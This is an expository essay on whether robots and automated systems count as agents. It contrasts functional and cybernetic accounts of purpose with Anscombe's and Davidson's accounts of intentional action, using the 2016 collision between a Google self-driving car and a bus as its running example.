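# Functions or intentions: two ways to decide whether a robot or automated system is an agent

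## Two questions to ask of a machine that seems to act

An agent is something that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Adult human beings are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether a robot or an automated system, such as a self-driving car, can also be an agent, and they have two main ways of deciding. One is to find out what functions the system performs: whether it pursues a goal, whether it does so on the basis of representations (internal states that stand for how things are and can be wrong about it), and whether it follows rules. The other, which goes back to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is to find out whether what the system did was intentional under some description, or whether the system did it for a reason. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed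 that for robots the inquiry should begin with functions. His paper opens with a minor traffic accident to which both approaches are easy to apply.

### The collision in Mountain View

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google had fitted with sensors and cameras was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, with a test driver in the front seat. It was in the far right-hand lane, which had room for two lines of traffic, and was about to turn right into Castro Street. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), Google's monthly report on the project that later became Waymo, describes what followed. Several weeks earlier, Google had begun giving its cars the ability to hug the right-hand side of such a lane before a turn, as human drivers do, so that the traffic behind can pass on the left. The Lexus did this and came upon sandbags near a storm drain. It stopped, waited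 for some other vehicles to pass, then began to angle back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a city bus that was passing at 15 mph.

*Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016), an Associated Press report, says nobody was hurt, including the 15 passengers on the bus. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the Lexus needed a tow and that the damage to the bus was mostly cosmetic.

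The car's sensors had detected the bus. Google wrote that the car "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it". The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same and did not take over. Google later reviewed the incident and thousands of variations on it in a simulator, then changed the software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The company also conceded "some responsibility". Nyholm attributes those words to the accident report, but Pritchard notes that they come from a separate statement and that the report does not address fault.

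People who described the accident readily used words for mental states. In its filing with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016), Google wrote that the car "signaled its intent" to turn right. Shepardson's Reuters report *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (2016) attributed the belief that the bus would slow to both the vehicle and the test driver, while Pritchard attributed it only to the driver. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, told Pritchard that "we thought the bus was going to slow down", and it is unclear whether "we" includes the car. Such phrases come naturally, but they are not evidence that the Lexus believed or intended anything.

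What functions did the car perform? It detected a stationary obstacle, stopped for it, and let several vehicles pass. It tracked a moving vehicle, forecast what that vehicle would do, and steered partly based on that forecast. It also followed a convention about where to wait before a right turn. It did badly at forecasting whether a bus would yield, and Google's engineers could describe that failure with some precision.

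The other approach starts from the fact that one movement has many true descriptions. The Lexus was moving left at 2 mph, getting round the sandbags, pulling out in front of a bus, and running into the bus. A human driver would have got round the sandbags on purpose and hit the bus by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a similar example, in which someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The act is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but unintentional under "alerting the burglar". Anscombe and Davidson both hold that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so hitting the bus would still be something the human driver did.

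On this view, the Lexus acted only if its movement was intentional under at least one description. "Getting round the sandbags" looks like the best candidate. If the car did that intentionally, then hitting the bus was also its action, though an unintentional one. If no such description exists, the car did not act at all, and the collision was a mere event, like a branch falling, however much computing went into it. Nothing in the accident report shows which is true.

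### Two meanings of "intentional"

In a very broad sense, anything that has effects acts. The bus and the Lexus acted on each other when they touched, and acid acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agents in this sense are virtually everywhere, so this sense is useless for deciding whether a particular machine is an agent. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. Their central case is intentional action, which is done on purpose and typically for a reason.

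Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that the bus will slow down is about the bus, and a wish to reach Castro Street is about the street. Despite the similar name, intentionality is different from intention, since beliefs have it even though people rarely, if ever, form them on purpose.

The two notions are easy to confuse, partly because English uses the adjective "intentional" for both. The same encyclopedia entry discusses intentional actions, which are purposeful, and intentional mental states, which have content, and it also uses "intentionality" for the purposefulness of an action. Nyholm does the same when he describes Anscombe and Davidson's approach as a focus on "intentionality", though descriptions and reasons belong to intentional action. The second reason is what philosophers call the standard theory of action, for which Davidson laid the groundwork.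 On this theory, a movement is an intentional action when the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Those states have intentionality, so a reader with the theory in mind can confuse the two notions without noticing.

The forecast in the Lexus was about the bus, and it was wrong. If any state inside a machine has intentionality, this forecast is a fair candidate, but it does not follow that the car did anything on purpose. A weather model's output is about tomorrow's rain and may also be wrong, yet nobody concludes that the model acts. An argument from "the car represented the bus" to "the car meant to pull out in front of it" needs at least one more premise.

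### Three senses of "function"

In the sense of "function" that matters most here, a system's functions are what it is able to do, such as avoid obstacles or follow a rule. This sense is modelled on *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975), which argues that when scientists assign functions to things, they explain the capacity of a larger system by breaking it down into the capacities of its parts. An assembly line can produce a product because each worker or machine can do its own task and the tasks follow in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one that helps explain the line's output.

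Cummins defines this precisely. Suppose *x* is a part of a system *s*, and *A* is an analysis of how *s* is able to do something. The function of *x* in *s* is to φ, relative to *A*, just in case *x* can φ in *s* and *A* adequately explains what *s* can do partly by appeal to that ability. Hearts both pump and make noise, but pumping counts as their function because the usual analysis explains how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, and it appeals to the pumping but not to the noise.

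Strictly speaking, functions in Cummins's sense belong to parts, while the system as a whole has capacities, which the analysis explains. Writers on machine agency are looser and call obstacle avoidance a function of the whole car, which does little harm as long as it is clear which capacity they mean. Cummins finds such an analysis more worth giving as the component capacities get simpler than the capacity they explain and more different from it in kind, and as the organisation that links them gets more complex. Where the explanation depends mostly on organisation, he thinks it plausible that a person and a machine could solve the same problem and that the explanation would be substantially the same for both.

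A state's causal role, by contrast, is what typically produces it and what it produces together with other states. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, uses pain as an example. Tissue damage tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and an action that separates the injured body part from whatever seems to be injuring it. The forecast in the Lexus also had a causal role. Roughly, data about the bus's position produced the forecast, and the forecast, together with the goal of returning to the centre of the lane, produced a movement to the left.

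The proper function of a thing is what it was selected or designed to do, where that selection or design explains why the thing exists. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, so a heart too diseased to pump still has pumping as its proper function. The idea comes from Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973), which Godfrey-Smith (1993) judges to have decisively re-oriented the debate. The name comes from a 1984 book by Ruth Millikan, and Millikan (2021) contrasts proper functions with what she calls "Cummins functions".

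What a thing does can differ from what it is for. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and stuck there. The local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so it serves as a sundial, though nobody put it there for that purpose. Conversely, the forecasting software in the Lexus was meant to anticipate other vehicles, but it could not anticipate a bus when it mattered.

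The three senses of "function" are not equally useful for deciding whether a robot is an agent. Proper functions concern the designers' reasons rather than the robot's. As Cummins points out, to say what part of an artefact is for is to give someone's reason for putting it there, and nobody doubts that Google's engineers act for reasons. Causal roles are too closely tied to intentional action to be studied separately from it. On the standard theory, a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, with beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the right movements in the right way. Anyone who holds that theory and has a full account of the causal roles inside the Lexus already knows whether it can act intentionally, so there is no second question to postpone. Functions performed commit the investigator to the least, and Nyholm proposes looking at them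 first.

### What agency is, and where to begin

Someone who favours functions might be making either of two claims. One is that agency consists in performing certain functions. The other is that, whatever agency consists in, we should start with a thing's functions when deciding whether it is an agent. A person can hold the second claim without the first, just as a doctor can start by taking a patient's temperature without thinking that illness consists in having a fever.

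Block draws a similar distinction between two doctrines in the philosophy of mind. Functional analysis is the research strategy of looking for explanations that break a system down into the capacities of its parts. Metaphysical functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. It holds that pain, for example, is whatever state has the causal role of pain. A psychologist can use functional analysis and still reject metaphysical functionalism.

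The two claims about agency are independent in the same way. Someone who agrees with Anscombe and Davidson about what agency is can still examine a robot's functions first, because those are easier to establish. And someone who thinks agency consists only of functions may prefer to start from reasons, believing that guessing what a system is trying to do is the quickest way to work out which functions to look for. Nyholm makes the claim about what to examine first, and says he has no principled disagreement with the other approach in general. But he also speaks of analysing types of agency in terms of functions, which is closer to the claim about what agency is.

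A machine that performed every function on the list but was plainly not an agent would refute the claim about what agency is. The claim that investigators should begin with functions rather than reasons would survive, provided that listing the functions had helped anyone find this out. Repeated cases in which investigators who begin with functions get stuck or go wrong, while those who begin with reasons do not, would count against it.

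The order of the two questions is a practical matter, and the first should be one that the available evidence can answer. California law obliged Google to keep the data from the moments before and after the collision, and its engineers also had the software and a simulator in which to vary the circumstances. No comparable record bears on whether the car had intentions. If having beliefs and desires requires the right kind of internal states, it is "far from obvious" that artificial systems have them, according to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The advantage of starting with functions is limited, however, because "pursues a goal on the basis of representations" is on most lists of functions, and the same entry counts the nature of representational mental states among the most controversial questions in the philosophy of mind. It is much harder to establish that the car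 represented the sandbags than that it stopped for them.

The first question should also distinguish between cases. Compare the Lexus with a parked car that rolls downhill and with an ordinary car on cruise control. A sceptic about machine intentions gives the same verdict on all three, but their functions differ a good deal. The rolling car regulates nothing, cruise control holds a speed, and the Lexus stops, waits and adjusts its path to other traffic. Functions do not separate every case, however. The test driver tracked the bus, expected it to yield and was wrong, and the same description fits the car. One obvious difference is that the driver could say why he or she expected the bus to yield, which a description limited to tracking and forecasting leaves out.

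Finally, the answer to the first question should not settle the second in advance. "The car believed that the bus would slow" sounds like a report of a function, but it already attributes a belief to the car. "The software forecast that the bus would slow, and the car moved left" is safer. Likewise, going straight from a list of functions to "so it is an agent" assumes the claim about what agency is. But a description can also be too neutral to tell cases apart. "It moved left at 2 mph" is neutral about intentions, but it could be equally true of the car that rolled downhill.

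## Purpose defined by feedback, 1943 to 1959

Examining a machine's functions requires a way to tell whether it pursues a goal without first settling whether it has beliefs or desires. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow offered one in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). (Teleology is the explanation of things by their purposes.) They held that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose, and that the same analysis of behaviour applies to it and to a cat chasing a mouse.

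The paper grew out of war work. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell could reach it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between how things are and a goal.

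### Sorting behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object through its inputs and outputs, ignoring what it is made of and how it works inside. They call this method "behavioristic" and use "functional" for the study of internal organisation. These names are confusing, because the behavioristic method is closer to asking what a system can do. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This covers nearly everything, so they narrow it in four steps.

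| Narrower class | What puts behaviour in it | Example | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy of its own output | A torpedo under power | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful | One may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A person lifting a glass to drink | A roulette wheel, a clock |
| Feedback | Signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on | A machine steering towards a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
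| Predictive | The object extrapolates the goal's path | A cat heading for where the mouse will be | An amoeba following whatever it reacts to |

Predictions are also ranked by order, according to how many things must be foreseen. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the stone's path as well. The three men thought it likely that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. Machines can be ranked in the same way. Cruise control uses feedback without prediction, while the Lexus in Mountain View was capable of at least first-order prediction, since it forecast the movement of a bus.

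The argument depends mostly on the second step. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but not toward any such condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works, since people can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have a purpose of its own.

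Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition of purpose, which depends on interpretation, is vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not which muscles to contract and in what order. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, makes the same point about picking up a pencil. Only an expert anatomist knows all the muscles involved, and even an anatomist could hardly contract each in turn at will.

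### Two devices and a tremor

Feedback makes the idea precise. An amplifier that returns part of its output as input, with the same sign, has positive feedback, which strengthens the signal but corrects nothing. With negative feedback, the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, so as to reduce that distance.

Suppose a torpedo steers by the noise of a ship's propellers and is pointing 10 degrees too far to the left. If it turns right by half the error, it will be off by 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on towards zero. If it turns by two and a half times the error, it will be 15 degrees off to the right, then 22.5 to the left, and it will miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe such growing swings in a machine that chases a light, and compare them to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a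 glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reports that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any disorder looked like this, and Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues went on to conjecture that the main job of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This conjecture is good evidence that their definition of purpose was useful, whatever its faults.

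A thermostat is a simpler case, though it fits the 1943 scheme less well. When set to 20 degrees, it turns the furnace on if the temperature falls below that and off if it rises above. The error is the difference between the setting and the reading, and the thermostat acts to reduce it. But the thermostat supplies none of the heat. Like a soaring bird, it controls energy that stays outside it, so under the scheme its behaviour is passive and cannot be purposeful. If the investigator counts the thermostat, furnace and fuel as one object, the behaviour becomes active and purposeful, even though the wiring is the same. Whether there is a purpose therefore depends partly on where the investigator draws the boundary.

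Neither device requires the future to affect the past, so both avoid what had long been the standard objection to teleology. The torpedo's rudder moves in response to the current error. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore use "teleological" only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

They are less clear about whether all purpose needs feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, yet they count the snake's strike as purposeful although it is too fast to be corrected on the way. Nahas suggests that a signal from the goal has to start purposeful behaviour but need not go on guiding it. This fits the snake's strike but not another of their examples, a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although it cannot sense light. No signal from the goal ever reaches this machine, and it is hard to see how it differs from a gun that someone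 has aimed.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the scheme too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he points out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a static object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also notes that *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* never defines "correlation", and he takes the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, a boulder that rolls downhill and comes to rest against a wall has reached a correlation with the wall. Only the requirement that the object supply its own energy keeps the boulder from counting as purposeful.

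Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complain that Taylor objects to practically everything, including their criteria for purpose and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. Their best argument is an example in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being is driving or mechanical sense organs and controls are guiding it.

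It makes very little difference to the man on the road, since he can predict the car's next turn equally well in both cases. But in a rejoinder, Taylor remarked that an agent, such as the driver, does not need to observe his own behaviour to infer his purpose. He also held that it is difficult to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His own account of purpose relied on belief and desire in a broad sense. For example, a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

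Nahas notes that in their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also revised their classification to include purposeful passive behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This removed the requirement that purposeful behaviour be active, which had excluded the boulder.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, shows that the two traditional tests for having a goal also admit many things that seem to have none. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl, from any direction, rolls back to the bottom. It passes both tests, because it can reach the same state from different starting points and it returns when something deflects it. The system that keeps the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, also passes both tests, but only this second system seems to have a goal.

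The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble in the bowl from the systems that have goals by adding a condition about independent variables, and Bedau considers several versions of it. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature qualifies. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated rules out the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the blood. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is built, but the marble's balance also depends on the bowl and disappears if the bowl breaks. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, because having a goal involves value.

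If he is right, having a goal is not the same as having feedback. It may still be sensible to look for feedback before asking harder questions, because doing so shows that the marble has no store of energy and no sensor, and that the mammal has organs that change what they do as the blood changes.

### Scheffler's two difficulties

In "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties that the exchange with Taylor had not resolved. One is that a goal may never be reached, or may not exist. If a crew fires a torpedo into an empty stretch of sea, it may circle until its fuel runs out. There is no ship for it to be correlated with, no signal comes from a ship, and the torpedo never reaches its supposed final condition. Yet it seems right to say that the torpedo is searching for a ship. Similarly, a woman can look for a ring that a thief melted down years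 ago.

The natural answer is that the torpedo would steer towards a ship if one came within range. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby argues that it is hard to state such a conditional without counterexamples, circularity or triviality, and that philosophers have had very similar trouble with dispositions such as fragility. For example, a torpedo with a jammed rudder would not steer towards the ship. One can add "provided that nothing keeps it from its goal", but then the definition of the goal refers to the goal itself. This is a serious problem for a theory of what goals are, but a smaller one for an engineer, who can free the rudder, put a ship in range and watch what the torpedo does.

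The other difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many goals. The torpedo approaching a ship is also approaching the source of a noise, and bringing about an explosion and its own destruction. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, its own sensor at 20 degrees, and the residents comfortable. Each device reliably does all of these things, so its behaviour alone does not show which one is its goal.

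Identifying a machine's goal also seems to require choosing a description, a problem that the Lexus raised for intentions and that an inquiry into functions seemed to avoid. If the family cat happens to fall asleep at 20 degrees, it does not follow that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at the temperature at which the cat falls asleep. The feedback loop is the same under every description, so we cannot use it to choose between them. We ascribe functions, like intentional actions, under descriptions, although nobody requires the thermostat to understand the description that applies to it.

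### Pulling the candidate goals apart

A defender of the feedback definition can answer that many of these candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. If someone puts a warm lamp next to the thermostat in a cold room, the furnace stays off while the residents shiver, so the loop regulates the temperature at the sensor. If a torpedo follows a noisy decoy towed away from the ship, it was pursuing the noise. Google's engineers could run similar tests on the Lexus in their simulator. A car whose only goal was to reach the centre of the lane would stop there, while a car whose goal was to reach Castro Street would drive on.

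These tests tend to place the goal inside the machine, which is awkward. Tampering with the torpedo's hydrophones shows that it was pursuing a certain balance between two internal signals, rather than the ship or the noise. Described this way, it can hardly ever go wrong. When it follows a decoy, the same behaviour is a mistake if the goal is the ship and a success if the goal is the balance of signals. Anyone who says that a machine got something wrong has therefore already described its goal as something outside the machine.

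The goal of a more capable device is less ambiguous. A torpedo might check the noise against a sonar echo, abandon a decoy, and find the ship again after its propellers stop. "It pursues the ship" predicts all of this behaviour, while "it pursues noise", or any other description that mentions only one signal, predicts it badly. The tests are therefore most informative for complicated machines, which people are also most inclined to call agents. Some ambiguity remains, because two goals may call for the same behaviour in every situation anyone has thought of trying, as can happen with agents that acquire their goals in training.

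The 1943 definition was meant to find a purpose in the machine's own working, so the wish of the navy that ordered the torpedo to sink ships does not settle what the torpedo's goal was. Nor does the interest of whoever is studying the system. As Bedau points out, there would then have been no goals before there were people, undiscovered organisms would have none, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal. It is safer to report a goal together with the conditions that favoured that description. "It kept its sensor near 20 degrees even when the rest of the room was colder" is less convenient than "it wanted the room warm", but another investigator can check it.

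## Anscombe and Davidson on action as intentional under a description, 1957 to 1990

A woman who turns up a thermostat can say, if asked why, that she is trying to warm the room, whereas the thermostat's wiring does not show whether its goal is a warm room or a warm sensor. Her answer picks out one of many true descriptions of what she is doing. Others may be that she is wearing out the dial and running up the gas bill. Elizabeth Anscombe based her account of intentional action on answers of this kind.

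The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* traces her interest in the subject partly to ethical disputes about killing. She held that bombing civilians to force a surrender is always murder, because the bomber chooses to kill the innocent as a means to an end. Doing something else that is statistically certain to kill innocent people might or might not be murder. The number of deaths could be the same in both cases, so the difference has to depend on exactly what the person is choosing to do.

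### The question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", and it does start from what people can ask one another rather than from their mental states.

The definition risks being circular, because the relevant sense of "Why?" and the phrase "reason for acting" each need the other to explain them. A lecture from the same year, which Anscombe (1981) reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, shows how hard this circularity is to avoid. A man who has knocked a cup off a table says, "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." He has answered a "why" question without giving a reason for acting. The fact that he mentioned something earlier than the action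 doesn't set his answer apart, because a killer who gives "he killed my father" as his reason also mentions something earlier.

Anscombe's solution is to collect the answers that show that the question "Why?" does not apply. One is "I did not know I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's plank or that the saw is squeaking. Anscombe, as quoted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, says that sawing Smith's plank is not something he is doing in addition to sawing the plank in front of him. If he does not know that the plank is Smith's, the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" does not apply, although "Why are you sawing?" still does.

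The question also fails to apply when a movement is involuntary. Anscombe cannot simply say so, since anyone who already understood "involuntary" would hardly need the rest of the account. She therefore marks off one class of involuntary movements without using the word, by relying on a kind of knowledge that people have of their own bodies. They can usually say where their limbs are without looking or inferring it from sensations. Someone whose leg jerks as he falls asleep knows in this way that it moved, but he can find out what caused the spasm only by investigating.

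The man who jumped at the face is harder to classify, because he knows without investigation both that he jumped and what made him jump. Anscombe calls the face a "mental cause". Mental causes can also prompt voluntary actions. A man pacing up and down may explain that a military band is exciting him, which tells us what prompted the pacing but not what appeals to him about it. Revenge is different because the avenger regards his father's death as a harm and means to do harm in return. Anscombe accepts that the distinction between mental causes and reasons is sometimes unclear, as when someone says that he put a thing down because he was told to.

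Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts that it made sense to ask "Why?" and says there was no reason. But Anscombe adds that this answer does not always make sense, and that if it were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such thing as intentional action. So a creature can act intentionally only if at least some of what it does has further reasons behind it, and one isolated movement is not enough.

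Anscombe denies that calling an action intentional attributes an extra feature to it at the time it is done. If she is right, an engineer who searches a robot's logs for the moment an intention occurred is looking for the wrong kind of thing.

### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is working the handle of a pump, sending water into a house's supply that contains enough poison to kill the people who live there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives most of a possible conversation with him. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he says he wants to replenish the house's water supply. If pressed, he may add that he wants to poison the inhabitants.

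His answers put four descriptions in order:

- A: he is moving his arm up and down.
- B: he is pumping water.
- C: he is replenishing the supply.
- D: he is poisoning the inhabitants.

Each description after A gives an intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and D also gives an intention with which he does A and B. Anscombe asks whether there are four actions or four intentions. She answers that there is one action with a series of descriptions, and that the last intention includes the earlier ones. Many other descriptions are also true of him. He may be making the pump click, for example, but if he hasn't noticed the noise, that description does not belong in the series.

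Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." On Anscombe's account the poisoning is then not intentional, because his answer doesn't give a reason for it. She denies that this lets people settle what they intend merely by what they say. If a man claims to be doing one thing in order that another should happen, he must treat "but if you do that, the other thing won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention. If he learns that the pipe to the house has burst and calmly goes on pumping, he was not pumping to fill the house's tank, or at any rate he no longer is. Like putting a warm lamp beside the thermostat, this check separates two descriptions that had previously gone together.

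The man need not run through the series in his head. Anscombe thinks it would be absurd to suppose that people normally set out such reasoning in full. She says she is describing an order among descriptions rather than a psychological process. For the same reason, she rejects the idea that the real intention is an inner act that starts the movement.

### Knowing what one is doing

If someone asks the man what he is doing, he can usually say "pumping" without looking at his arm. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge, which is the knowledge agents have, without observation, of what they are intentionally doing. Yet it seems that he can find out only by observation whether water is moving through the pipe, so it can look as if he knows only his intention and has to check the rest.

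Anscombe's reply uses a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man has butter on his list and buys margarine, he made his mistake in the shop, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopper's list, because when it disagrees with what she does, the mistake is in what she does.

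Anscombe considers a man who directs a project he cannot see, by giving orders, and asks how he can know what is going on if nobody carries them out. Part of her answer is that many descriptions of what people bring about are, in form, descriptions of intentions carried out. Whether "he is paying his gas bill" is true depends on what people have in mind, whereas "the stove is burning" can be true regardless. If the director's orders are not carried out, he is wrong about what is happening, but if they are, he knows it in a way that a visitor inspecting the site does not.

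### The bird on the limed twig

In "Under a Description" (1979), Anscombe addressed misunderstandings of her phrase. Some readers took "his action under the description *d*" to name a special sort of object. She replied that "under the description *d*" belongs with the predicate. If a man puts a book down on a table without noticing that he is putting it in a puddle of ink, he performs one action, which is intentional under the description "putting the book on the table" and unintentional under the description "putting the book in a puddle of ink". Similarly, a man may receive one salary as a judge and another as a lecturer without being two men. Nor does it make sense to say that something *happened* under one description and not under another. An event happens under every description that is true of it, though people may know it, want it or explain it under only some of them.

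Others wanted a theory of when two events are the same. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that if someone says "Hello" loudly, saying it and saying it loudly are two actions. Anscombe thought that she and Davidson meant something nobody disputes. For example, the executioner of Charles I did not have to do anything more to kill the king after cutting off his head.

One objection in Anscombe's list, which matters a good deal for machines, is that animals without language can have intentions, so an intention cannot always be under a description. She answers with the example of a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. The twig is smeared with bird-lime, a sticky substance used for catching birds. The bird wanted to land on the twig but not on bird-lime, so its single landing was intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. We supply the descriptions,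 and the bird needs no thoughts about them, so Anscombe concludes that its lack of language "has no bearing on this".

Anscombe allows that one may argue about whether the bird has beliefs, but thinks one can call its landing intentional without entering that argument. It is less clear that one can also avoid arguing about whether the bird wants anything. Her example relies on the bird wanting seed, which nobody doubts, whereas it is disputed whether a robot wants anything.

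### Primary reasons

Donald Davidson adopted the idea that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others, and combined it with a claim that Anscombe rejected. His example in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), is much like that of the burglar. Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler, all in a single action. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but it would be wrong to say that he alerted the prowler for that reason, even though flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same event.

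A reason therefore explains an action only under a certain description. For Davidson, *R* is a primary reason why someone performed action *A* under description *d* only if *R* consists of a favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") towards actions with a certain property and a belief that *A*, under *d*, has that property. In the example, the property is turning on the light, *d* is "flipping the switch", and the belief is that flipping the switch will turn on the light.

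Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, social conventions and passing urges, and the agent need not approve of them. Davidson imagines a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint and finally does, without ever thinking it worth doing. Pro attitudes are also general, in that any of an indefinite number of actions would satisfy a man who wants to turn on the light, not just one particular flick of the finger at one particular instant.

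Anscombe could agree with much of this, but Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action. His main argument is that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. He borrows the example of a driver who raises his arm when approaching a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it. This gives him a reason to raise his arm, but he might have been waving to a friend instead. If he had both reasons, Davidson thinks, he acted on the one that caused the movement. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that the argument depends on there being no real alternative to the causal account. Critics had said that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, but the driver's action fits the pattern of signalling before a turn whether he is signalling or waving.

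### Three ways to spill coffee

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson asks which events in a person's life are his actions. He describes three cases in which it would be correct to say that a man spilled his coffee. The man might spill it on purpose, he might spill the contents of his cup on purpose, thinking it was tea, or someone might jog his hand. He acts in the first two cases but not in the third. The second case counts as an action because he was still doing something intentionally, namely emptying the cup.

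A naval officer fires a torpedo at a ship he thinks is the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* was his action, because it was the same event as his attempt to sink the ship in front of him. It would also have been his action if he had pressed the firing button believing it would summon a steward. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent.

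From such cases Davidson draws the criterion that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under at least one description. The officer intentionally sank the ship in front of him but did not intentionally sink the *Bismarck*, although the two descriptions refer to the same event. We therefore cannot sort events into intentional actions and the rest, because the same sinking would go into both groups. We can still sort events into actions and the rest, because the criterion requires only that a suitable description exist, and whether one exists does not depend on how we refer to the event. The sinking of the *Bismarck* is thus the officer's action, even though he did not know which ship he was sinking.

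An agent's deeds extend to the consequences of what he does. If a man intentionally moves his finger and the movement alerts a prowler, then he alerted the prowler. Davidson calls this the accordion effect, a term he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, and thinks it applies only to agents. "The ball broke the window" is short for saying that the ball's motion caused the window to break. "The Lexus hit the bus" can be short for something similar, so the active verb isn't evidence that the car acted.

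Misreading a sign is an action, even though nobody does it on purpose, because anyone who misreads a sign is trying to read it. So if we say that the Lexus misjudged the bus, and mean what we would mean of a driver, we assume that the Lexus was trying to judge it.

Davidson hoped to explain agency without appealing to intention but did not succeed. He admits that his criterion analyses "the obscure by appeal to the more obscure". This makes the criterion hard to apply to a machine. It extends agency from one description of an act to all the others, but someone has to establish agency under the first description by other means.

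### The climber who lost his grip

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson shows that a primary reason can cause a movement without making it an intentional action. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This want and belief give him a reason to let go, and they cause his hold to loosen by unnerving him, but he does not let go on purpose.

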